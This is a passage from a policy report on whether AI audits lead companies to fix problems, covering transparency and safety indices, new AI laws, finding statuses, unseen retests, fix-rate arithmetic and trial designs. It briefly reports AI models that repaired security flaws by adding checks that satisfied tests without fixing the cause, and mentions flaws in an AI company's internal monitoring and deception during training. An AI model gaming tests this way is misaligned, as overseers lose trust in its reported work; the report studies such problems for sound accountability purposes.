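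This is stronger evidence than the Gender Shades comparison because the cut-off created similar groups to compare. But it mainly shows that publicity about one employer can change how others behave. The AI equivalent would be a rival company that reads about our chatbot and tests its own in Welsh. The workplaces also had another reason to act, since the agency that issued the press release could inspect and fine them next. A report from an evaluator without such powers may achieve much less.

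### Scoring AI companies year after year

Some organisations publish regular scores for AI companies instead of individual findings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by academics, gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. The index measures openness, so a company could score well without fixing the problems it discloses.

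*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise came from asking companies to submit their own reports. In their 2024 reports, companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators.

The changes companies made between their draft and final scores in 2025 are the clearest sign that scoring changes behaviour. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week for an initial response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. The draft scores very probably caused most of these changes, because they came quickly and addressed specific gaps. But these were changes to disclosures, and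 improving a safeguard is much harder than describing it to a researcher.

The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers made the index stricter. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. The index also covered a different set of companies. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven got lower scores. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

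Some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, so scoring well did not ensure that either would stay open.

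The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This fits the idea that publicity works better on companies whose customers read reports. However, Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39.

#### The AI Safety Index

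The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. The table gives the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, of the seven companies that appear in each of the last three editions of its index. The scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

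| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The average of these seven scores rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. Small changes mean little, because the institute changed some of the experts and indicators between editions, and the experts could decide which indicators mattered most. The summer 2026 edition added indicators for military use and major safety incidents, which could have lowered some companies' scores even if their practices didn't change.

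The index also partly measures how companies respond to the institute itself. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still have good safeguards.

It is easier to tell whether companies listened from the institute's specific requests than from its scores. In July 2025, it asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which explain how employees can report a danger and what protection they will get. OpenAI was then the only company that had published its policy, which it did after media reports about terms that stopped former employees from criticising it. A year later, Anthropic had published its policy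 too. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details with the institute or published related material, but not a full policy, and xAI had published none.

Even Anthropic's change is hard to credit to the index. A separate campaign, described in *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, asked for the same thing and cited the index in support. California had also passed a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Any of these could have persuaded Anthropic, or it might have planned to publish anyway. The institute asked every company that lacked a public policy to publish one, so Anthropic can't be compared with a similar company that wasn't asked.

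Other requests had less effect. The institute asked Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish safety frameworks in 2025, and neither had done so by the summer of 2026. It also asked Meta to test its models more thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Meta ran more tests, but the experts still gave it a D+ for assessing risks.

Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, among the most important promises in their frameworks. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, so a reader who looked only at the score would have missed the change in its commitment.

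A C+ for risk assessment can embarrass a company's managers, but engineers can't tell from it which filter to repair. Evaluators who publish scores should therefore attach a few specific requests to each one and report in the next edition whether the company met them. The institute's 2025 requests are a good start, but its 2026 edition mostly lists new recommendations without reviewing the old ones.

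### What the law can now compel

Publicity is most useful when it reaches someone who can impose a penalty. The table compares three recent laws on the most capable AI models.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Penalties | Can a regulator order a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in some cases |
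| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California's | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Not directly |

The EU AI Act goes furthest in letting a regulator make developers fix problems. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, and it can fine a developer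 that ignores its demands.

These powers belong to the Commission, and a private evaluator's report doesn't trigger them automatically. The evaluator can send its evidence to the Commission's AI Office, which may then investigate. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public transparency from developers, apart from a summary of their training data. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

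California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly makes companies keep promises they wrote themselves. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model until it passes a certain safety test, the state's attorney general can sue the company for releasing a model that failed. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies do rewrite such promises, as the retreat from pause commitments shows.

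The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A bad test result doesn't normally count as an incident, so an evaluator's finding could stay private until someone gets hurt. The law comes closer to requiring a response when an employee anonymously reports a danger through the company's internal process. The company must then give that employee monthly updates on its investigation and on what it has done. The law doesn't give outside evaluators this right, but they could ask for the same updates in their contracts.

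New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have forced a company to fix a serious finding before launch. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's, although New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company complies with the law, not whether it has fixed every problem an evaluator has found.

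None of these laws is likely to help with the Welsh chatbot. California's covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's powers over general-purpose models are mainly for systemic risks, and 450 fraudulent emails a month would probably not qualify. Consumer-protection or fraud law might apply, but only after someone had lost money. For most ordinary findings, the evaluator's contract is therefore still the best place to require a repair. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements is a better model for such a contract than any of the three laws, because it included dated targets and the option of going to court.

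### Whether publicity costs auditors their access

A company that expects bad publicity may decide not to let evaluators in. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements using data that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and suggested that a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission had required it to disable the accounts, but a commission official publicly rejected that suggestion.

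Cooperation with public scoring has also declined. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the transparency index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, when it received a failing grade.

These cases don't show that criticism generally drives companies away. Companies gave the transparency index other reasons for declining in 2025, including that their staff were too busy, although a company might not admit that it feared a bad score. Fourteen companies took part in 2024, soon after a first edition in which the highest score was 54 out of 100. Five leading companies also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025 despite the institute's low grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called their participation a win for transparency.

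The risk depends largely on what access the evaluator needs. Gender Shades used the same access that any paying customer had, so it didn't need the companies' cooperation. Someone testing a chatbot's answers in Welsh can often do the same, if the terms of service allow it. An evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model or test the filter separately needs permission, and has much more to lose.

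A simple calculation shows when publicity is still worthwhile:

number of fixes = number of findings × share that the company fixes

Suppose an evaluator who reports privately finds 50 problems and the company fixes 20% of them, or 10. If the prospect of publication raises that share to 40%, the evaluator needs to find only 25 problems to get the same number fixed. On these invented figures, publication would be worthwhile even if the company restricted access in response and the evaluator lost almost half of its findings. But some problems are more serious than others, and the evaluator would probably lose the ones that only an insider could find, such as deception during training. Missing a few of those could matter more than getting several more filters repaired.

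Evaluators can reduce the conflict by agreeing on the terms of publication before they start. The disputes over access at OpenAI show how difficult it is to agree once the work is under way. The contract should set a publication date that applies whether the results are good or bad, list the details that will stay private, and give the company space to reply. It should also let the evaluator disclose that the company withdrew access early, so that a company that shut out the evaluator who found the Welsh problem couldn't keep it secret.

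## Checking that a fix works and closing the finding

Suppose instead that the company meets its deadline. On 26 February the filter team reports that it has retrained the filter and that the chatbot now refuses 99 of the evaluator's 100 fraudulent requests in Welsh. The company asks the evaluator to close the finding, but it is too early to do so. The team had those 100 requests while it was retraining the filter, which may have learned to block only them.

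The evaluator should take five steps before closing the finding:

1. Change its status to "reported fixed", and record the date and the version of the filter.
2. Ask the company for evidence of what it changed.
3. Repeat the original test on the product that customers use.
4. Run a related test that the company has not seen.
5. Test again when the company releases the next version.

The evidence could be the record of the code change, the team's own results from before and after the change, and confirmation that the new filter is running for every customer. The evaluator can check the last point by sending the original requests from an ordinary customer account. This is a weak test of the fix, but it quickly catches one that was only installed on the company's test server.

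Suppose the chatbot again refuses 99 of the original 100 requests, but only 710 of 1,000 new ones. Its refusal rate rose by 44 percentage points on the original requests, from 55% to 99%, but by only 16 on the new ones, to 71%. The record should show that the repair helped, but the finding stays open because the chatbot missed its target of 95%.

If a later repair passes, the result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. For the next version, the evaluator should rerun the saved test and add some new requests.

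An evaluator with 60 findings can't do all this for each one, so it makes sense to take every step for the serious findings and check a random sample of the other repairs. If one in ten of those has failed, a sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If it does include one, the evaluator should check the rest of the repairs too.

### Statuses and who can set them

A list that marks findings only as "open" or "closed" can't distinguish a promise from a repair. The statuses below do.

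| Status | What it means | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The company has the finding but has not replied | Evaluator |
| Accepted | The company agrees that there is a problem and has promised to act | Company |
| Disputed | The company rejects the finding and has given its reasons | Company |
| Reported fixed | The company states that it has made the change | Company |
| Verified fixed | The product has passed the original test and an unseen one | Evaluator |
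| Closed, fixed | The next version has passed too | Evaluator |
| Closed, not fixed | The company won't fix the problem, and more discussion is pointless | Evaluator, after telling the board |
| Withdrawn | The finding was wrong or duplicated another one | Evaluator |

Recruitment companies accepted 97% of the UK Information Commissioner's Office's recommendations. Those recommendations would all start as "accepted", and many might never move past that status. An outside review in October 2026 found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected production, but the reviewers had not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

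The company shouldn't be able to close a finding, because it has the most to gain from closing it. The evaluator may be too lenient, so a second evaluator should run the unseen test for serious findings. The company needs someone to appeal to if it thinks an evaluator is keeping a finding open unfairly.

The contract should include advance payment for the retest, because otherwise the evaluator may have moved on to other work by the time the company finishes the repair. If nobody is available to test the repair, the finding should stay at "reported fixed" until someone does.

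### Why the evaluator needs an unseen test

After Gender Shades, several companies reduced their programs' errors in guessing a person's gender. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) looked at what else those programs did. They collected photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they ran the photographs through programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Earlier public audits had tested how well the Microsoft and Amazon programs guessed gender, but no public audit had covered Clarifai.

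The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that each program served best and worst.

| Company | Gender | Age | Name | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 |

Microsoft's and Amazon's systems had almost no gap on the task that researchers had publicly audited, but a gap of about 29 points when guessing the ages of the same people. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

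The table doesn't prove this. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the earlier audits, so we don't know whether they had changed. Guessing age is also harder than guessing gender. Microsoft's program got the gender right 99.94% of the time, which left almost no room for a gap, but was within eight years of the right age only 74% of the time. Clarifai's 19-point gap does suggest that gender gaps don't disappear by themselves, but Clarifai is only one company.

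The gender fixes also seem to have worked on new people. Gender Shades used photographs of politicians, and Microsoft's program did as well on photographs of celebrities, so it had probably not just learned the original test. However, the celebrity photographs came from an existing collection, so the companies could have trained on some of them. An evaluator who had reported Microsoft's gender gap could still have closed that finding and opened a new one about age.

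The same distinction applies to the Welsh chatbot. The evaluator should decide whether to close the finding by testing new fraudulent bank emails in Welsh, including some in slang or a mixture of Welsh and English. The evaluator might also try Irish, or requests for fake invoices, but should report any failures there as new findings. If every related problem kept the old finding open, the company could never finish fixing it and might stop trying.

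#### What later tests found

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) retested the Microsoft and Amazon programs on the same celebrity photographs used in *Saving Face* two years earlier. Accuracy had fallen slightly for gender and by more than 15% for age. Part of Amazon's drop in age accuracy may come from the scoring, because its program gives an age range and the researchers used the midpoint. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat an audit after a company has passed it.

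Jaiswal and colleagues also made the photographs grainy, as a social media filter might. Microsoft's program then had a gap of at least 30% between its results for white and Black people on every task they tested, including gender. The program had passed on clean photographs but failed on slightly worse ones, which are common outside a laboratory.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found similar evidence when they asked two AI models to repair six serious security flaws in software. The models rarely repaired a flaw completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit it, or added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The researchers chose complex flaws, and newer models may do better. But a developer that asks an AI model to fix a filter, and gives it the evaluator's 100 requests to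 check its work, could easily get a similarly incomplete repair.

#### Keeping the test unseen

A company whose fix fails on unseen requests may object that they were harder than the ones in the report. The evaluator can prevent this by writing 1,100 requests at the start, choosing 100 at random for the report and keeping the other 1,000 private. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets is then due to chance. The evaluator shouldn't send the private requests to the chatbot before the company makes its fix, because the company may log them.

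The evaluator can also publish a hash of the private requests, a short code calculated from the file that contains them. After the test, the company can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody swapped in harder requests after seeing the repair.

Even a good unseen test measures only the result. Raji and colleagues recommend that auditors also examine how a company works. They cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more tax after auditors began to check their internal processes as well as their documents. For the chatbot, the evaluator could ask whether the company now tests every new filter in Welsh before release, since the problem may well come back if it doesn't.

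### How two US agencies follow up

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, generally checks the status of each recommendation at least once a year. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025 says that staff credit a recommendation with a benefit only after obtaining documents that show what the agency did.

GAO also publishes the share of past recommendations that agencies have implemented, which was 77% in 2025 against a target of 80%. It used to calculate this share after four years but switched to five in 2025, explaining that complex problems involving several agencies take longer to solve. The change is reasonable, but an extra year can raise the share even if agencies work no faster, so the 77% can't be compared directly with GAO's earlier four-year figures.

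GAO treats this share as a measure of its own performance, which gives it some reason to make easy recommendations or accept weak evidence. An AI evaluator that advertised a high fix rate would have the same incentive. GAO's letters about unfinished work are easier to copy without creating that incentive. In 2025, it sent 31 letters to the heads of departments and agencies about the recommendations that most needed their attention. An evaluator could send a similar letter to an AI company's chief executive every year.

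GAO also separates complete from partial action in some of its figures. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* covers 2,148 recommendations made since 2011 about federal programs that duplicate one another. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of them (72%) and partly addressed another 124. If GAO had published only the combined figure of 77%, readers might have thought that all of those recommendations had been fully addressed.

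The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, grades the replies to its recommendations. While a recommendation is open, the Board judges whether the recipient's plan is acceptable. NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists several ways to close it, and the Board decides whether the recipient exceeded the request, fulfilled it, met the same goal in another way, or refused.

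A finding can therefore be closed without being fixed. NTSB (2019) announced in July that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of most wanted safety improvements. Six had led to action the Board considered acceptable or better, one had led to unacceptable action, and a newer recommendation had replaced the eighth.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the Board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed nine as unacceptable. Of the 76 that the Board closed with one of these two grades, 88% were acceptable, but that figure leaves out every recommendation that is still open, including any that recipients have ignored for years. Dividing 67 by 131 would also be a poor measure of how often recipients follow the Board's advice, because many of the 67 probably date from earlier years.

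The Board's definitions depend on whether the recipient's reply indicates that the work is complete. They don't require anyone to repeat a test. An AI evaluator can usually do better by repeating the test, because sending a chatbot 1,000 requests is much easier than checking a repair on every aircraft of a certain type.

### A proposal that blocks releases

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a set of statuses with stronger consequences. They worry that AI now writes so much of the code at AI companies that the staff no longer understand it. In their proposed audit, staff would have to explain a piece of work to an independent auditor without help from AI. Each audit would then have one of six statuses.

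| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues |
| Conditional Pass | A manager must correct a smaller gap in understanding by a deadline |
| Failure | The company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, and an executive must correct the problem by a deadline |
| Unable to Assess | The same restrictions apply until the audit meeting takes place |
| Appeal Pending | Any existing restrictions stay in force |
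| Remediation Verified | The restrictions end |

After a conditional pass, the manager tells the auditors when the work is done, and they hold a follow-up meeting to check it. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything.

The company gains nothing by delaying the meeting or filing a weak appeal, because the restrictions stay in force either way. An evaluator could apply the same rule to the Welsh chatbot by keeping email drafting in Welsh switched off until the status is "verified fixed". But Bodkin and colleagues include no status for a repair that the company has reported and nobody has checked. A team that finished in a week and is waiting for a slow auditor would look the same as a team that has done nothing. Adding a "reported fixed" status would show whether the team or the auditor is causing the delay.

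### Three ways to calculate a fix rate

Once each finding has a status and a date, an evaluator can calculate how many the company has fixed. The result depends heavily on which findings the evaluator includes.

| Age of finding | Reported | Accepted | Verified fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90 days | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| 90 days or less | 60 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 |

The same 30 repairs give three different rates:

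fixes among accepted findings = 30/40 = 75%

fixes among all findings = 30/100 = 30%

fixes among findings older than 90 days = 24/40 = 60%

The company will probably prefer to publish 75%, which makes it look responsive. But it can raise this rate by rejecting more findings. If it had accepted only 32 findings, the same repairs would have produced a rate of 94%.

A critic may prefer 30%, which makes the company look negligent. Findings that arrived yesterday count as failures in this rate, so an evaluator could cut it to 20% by sending another 50 the day before the count. The Belfer Center's count has a milder form of this problem because some of its reports were less than four months old.

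The 60% rate is usually the fairest of the three, because the company has had at least 90 days to fix every finding in it and can't remove any by rejecting them. It still doesn't show whether the company met a 90-day deadline. If eight of those 24 repairs took more than 90 days, the company fixed only 16 of the 40 findings (40%) on time.

None of these rates accounts for severity, so a company could reach 60% by fixing every minor problem and ignoring the dangerous ones. The evaluator should calculate the rate separately for serious findings and choose the method before seeing the results.

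### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic's public record of software flaws shows how much these choices matter. Here the AI company acts as the auditor. It uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers who look after each program and have to repair it. Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026.

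VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger in November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had not yet reported 193, and the rest were duplicates or withdrawn.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of repairs on the same site. By 2 November, it knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are those of the 629 that are also listed as "fixed" in the ledger. The table shows how the rate changes with the choice of figures.

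| Repairs | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed | 37,966 possible flaws that the models found | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed | 5,083 marked fixed or reported | 4.3% |
| 629 patched | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |
| 629 patched | 3,635 to which maintainers replied | 17.3% |

The 0.6% rate provides almost no information about the maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of the 37,966. The 17.3% rate isn't a rate among accepted findings, because a maintainer can reply to reject a report, and the 629 include flaws that maintainers patched without replying.

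The public totals set only rough limits on the patch rate for reports older than 90 days. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the figures for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. By November, all of those reports were more than five months old. Their patch rate would be 6% if maintainers had patched none of the others since May, and 39% if all 629 patches were for these early reports. These limits are approximate because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals, as *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains.

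So maintainers had left most of the early reports unpatched, even on the most generous assumption. By contrast, companies fixed 95.5% of the flaws Google's Project Zero found before it published them. But Project Zero reported about 2,100 flaws over more than a decade, whereas Anthropic reported over 5,000 to 680 projects in about a year. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and some did not describe real flaws. According to Poireault, the maintainer of the widely used program curl examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. A report may therefore go unfixed because the auditor made a mistake or because a volunteer maintainer is overworked.

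VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" and reports that between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed. This comparison is unfair because most of those possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, but the figures for reported flaws are also discouraging. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 entries in September that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed. By November there were 4,866. Many of the new reports were too recent to expect a repair, but the backlog was clearly growing much faster than the list of repairs. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

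By the definitions in this section, even the 629 are not "verified fixed". Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a patch appears after the flaw is reported, without requiring anyone to test whether the patch works. Anthropic also warns that users may not have installed the patch.

In other ways the ledger is a good model for AI audits. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it can safely reveal the details, so anyone can later check that it hasn't rewritten the finding. It never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. An AI company would find it hard to remove an embarrassing finding from a record like this.

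Anthropic has been less strict about its deadline. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had still not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and gives their maintainers another 30 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's reason is that other people's AI models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so it can no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for 90 days.

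The shorter deadline may speed up repairs, but it will also make fix rates harder to compare. If Anthropic starts calculating the fix rate from reports older than 30 days, the rate could fall even if maintainers work as fast as before, because the calculation will include newer reports. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing three dates for each flaw: when it reported the flaw, when the maintainer released a patch, and when someone tested the patch. Anyone could then calculate the rate after 30 days, 90 days or a year, and see how many repairs had passed a test.

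## Testing whether one audit design works better than another

Suppose the evaluator in our example starts naming an owner and a deadline in every report. Over the next year, the share of findings the company fixes within 90 days rises from 40% to 55%. The new format may have helped, but the company may also have hired more engineers, or the evaluator may have found easier problems. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart only by using both formats during the same period, on similar findings.

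### Why there is so little direct evidence

Researchers know very little about which kinds of AI audit lead to fixes, partly because there are few developers to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covered 12 companies, whereas the English trial of letters about antibiotics covered 1,581 general practices. If six of 12 AI companies received a new kind of audit, a change of chief executive at one company could noticeably alter the result.

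The outcomes are also mostly private. The Belfer Center study could count only the responses that companies announced. Embedded evaluators could also see fixes that companies never announce.

Finally, the audited companies are not a random sample. A careful company may be more likely both to invite an evaluator and to fix problems. If careful companies fix 60% of their problems and careless ones 20%, with or without an audit, and only the careful ones invite auditors, audits will appear to raise the fix rate by 40 percentage points even though they have no effect.

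Comparing evaluators has a similar weakness. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that few outside evaluators appear in developers' system cards, and that the same ones recur across companies. Brundage and colleagues describe wide differences in the scope, access and rigour of outside assessments. If companies fix more of one evaluator's findings than another's, any of these differences could be the reason.

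### Randomising the format within one audit

An evaluator with 60 findings about one product could sort them into pairs that are similarly severe and hard to fix, then toss a coin to decide which finding in each pair gets a full recommendation, with a likely cause, an owner and a test to confirm the fix. The other would get the usual short paragraph. After 90 days, someone who doesn't know which format each finding had would repeat the original tests to see which problems had been fixed.

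Because chance decides the format, a large difference in repairs would be good evidence that the format affects what this company fixes. It wouldn't show that other companies would respond the same way. It also wouldn't show that audits work, because the company would have heard about all 60 problems.

The difference could also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the company's engineers have time for 20 repairs in 90 days, regardless of how the evaluator writes the report. If they fix 15 of the 30 findings written in the new format, with full recommendations, and five of the 30 written in the old one, the new format looks three times as effective, but the total is still 20. To check for this, the evaluator can also randomise whole audits, so that some use only the new format and others only the old one, and compare the total number of repairs.

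The most serious findings should stay out of the experiment. If a model helps with a dangerous weapon, the company should get the clearest report the evaluator can write.

### Staggering the start across companies

Some changes, such as a duty to reply to every finding within 30 days, have to apply to a whole company. A regulator could introduce this duty at one company each quarter, in random order. Each quarter, researchers would compare the companies already under the duty with those still waiting.

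Every company eventually gets the new rule, which may make the experiment easier to accept. Comparing companies within the same quarter also controls for events that affect the whole industry, such as a new law, but not for events at a single company, such as a major release just after its start date. Companies that know their start date might prepare early, or postpone repairs until the regulator starts counting.

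The number of companies limits how convincing the result can be. Three companies can start in only six orders, so if the rule did nothing, there would still be a 1 in 6 chance of drawing the order that fits the results perfectly. Four companies have 24 possible orders, which reduces this chance to about 4%, and five have 120. Real results will rarely fit perfectly, so a regulator would want more companies than these figures suggest.

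### Reporting only some of the problems

To find out whether reporting a problem makes the company more likely to fix it, an evaluator needs some problems that it has found but not yet reported. Suppose it tests the chatbot in 20 languages in which the filter is weak. It reports the results for 10 of them, chosen at random, and tests all 20 again after two months:

effect of reporting = change in the reported languages − change in the unreported languages

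If the average refusal rate rises from 55% to 90% in the reported languages and from 57% to 70% in the unreported ones, the estimated effect is 35 − 13 = 22 percentage points. The company was already improving its chatbot, and an evaluator who measured only the reported languages would have credited the audit with all 35 points.

One repair can affect both groups. If the Welsh fix also improves the filter in Irish, where the evaluator hasn't reported the problem, the calculation will underestimate the benefit. It will overestimate the benefit if engineers abandon their own work on the Irish problem to fix the Welsh one. The evaluator can reduce both errors by choosing largely unrelated problems, such as fraud in one group of languages and privacy in a separate product.

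Withholding a problem also leaves users exposed to it. The evaluator should therefore use this design only for minor problems, and the company should agree to the delay in advance. The evaluator should report the withheld problems after the second test, and stop early if one of them turns out to be serious.

### How many findings a trial needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare an old report format with a new one, and counts how many findings lead to a response. The number of findings needed in each group is roughly:

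*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

*p*<sub>1</sub> is the response rate with the old format and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the rate with the new one. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², computed from unrounded values. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when the formats are equally good, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a difference of the chosen size.

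In the Belfer Center study, 14% of significant-risk findings had a documented response. If the new format raised this by 6.2 points, the average gain in the Cochrane review, the calculation would be:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.202 × 0.798) / 0.062² ≈ 575

The table gives the results for other gains. The last column assumes that evaluators keep publishing significant-risk findings at the rate in that study, about 51 a year (179 in three and a half years).

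| Gain in percentage points | Findings in each group | Years to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 196 |
| 6.2 | 575 | 22 |
| 10 | 238 | 9 |
| 20 | 68 | 3 |

The Cochrane figure comes mostly from comparisons of feedback with no feedback, and the difference between two kinds of feedback is probably smaller. A trial that relied on published findings could therefore detect, within a few years, only a very large improvement. A 20-point gain is conceivable, since one decision by a manager can fix an AI problem completely, but nobody should count on it.

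Access to private results would help, because an evaluator could include less serious findings and count repairs that companies never announce. But including these would also change the response rate. If companies already fix half of all findings, detecting a gain of 6.2 points takes about 1,013 findings in each group. Measuring how far each refusal rate moved, as in the test of 20 languages, may be more efficient than counting each problem as fixed or not fixed.

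#### What clustering does to these numbers

The formula assumes that findings are independent, but findings from one company share the same managers, budget and attitude to auditors. If the trial randomises whole companies, the evaluator therefore has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of findings per company and *ρ* is the correlation between findings from the same company. When planning their blood-transfusion trials, Stanworth and colleagues expected 45 patients from each hospital or group of hospitals and a correlation of 0.05, which made the multiplier 3.2. They calculated that to detect a gain of 6 points they needed 152 of these hospitals or groups and 6,840 patients, who would provide about as much information as 2,100 independent patients.

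AI evaluators can't recruit 152 frontier developers. With a correlation of 0.05, the findings from one company are worth at most 20 independent ones (1/*ρ*), however many the evaluator collects. Six companies in each group would therefore give each group at most as much information as 120 independent findings. A trial of that size could detect a gain of 20 points if each company supplied about 25 findings, but it would be far too small to detect a gain of 6.2 points. The correlation may well be higher at AI companies, where a single policy can determine the response to every report. At 0.2, six companies would be worth at most 30 independent findings, which is too few to detect even a 20-point gain.

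If the evaluator randomly splits each company's findings between the two groups, the differences between companies largely cancel out. But if one faulty translation program causes five of the findings, a single repair may fix them all, so the evaluator should put those five in the same group and count them as one.

### An experiment with six changes at once

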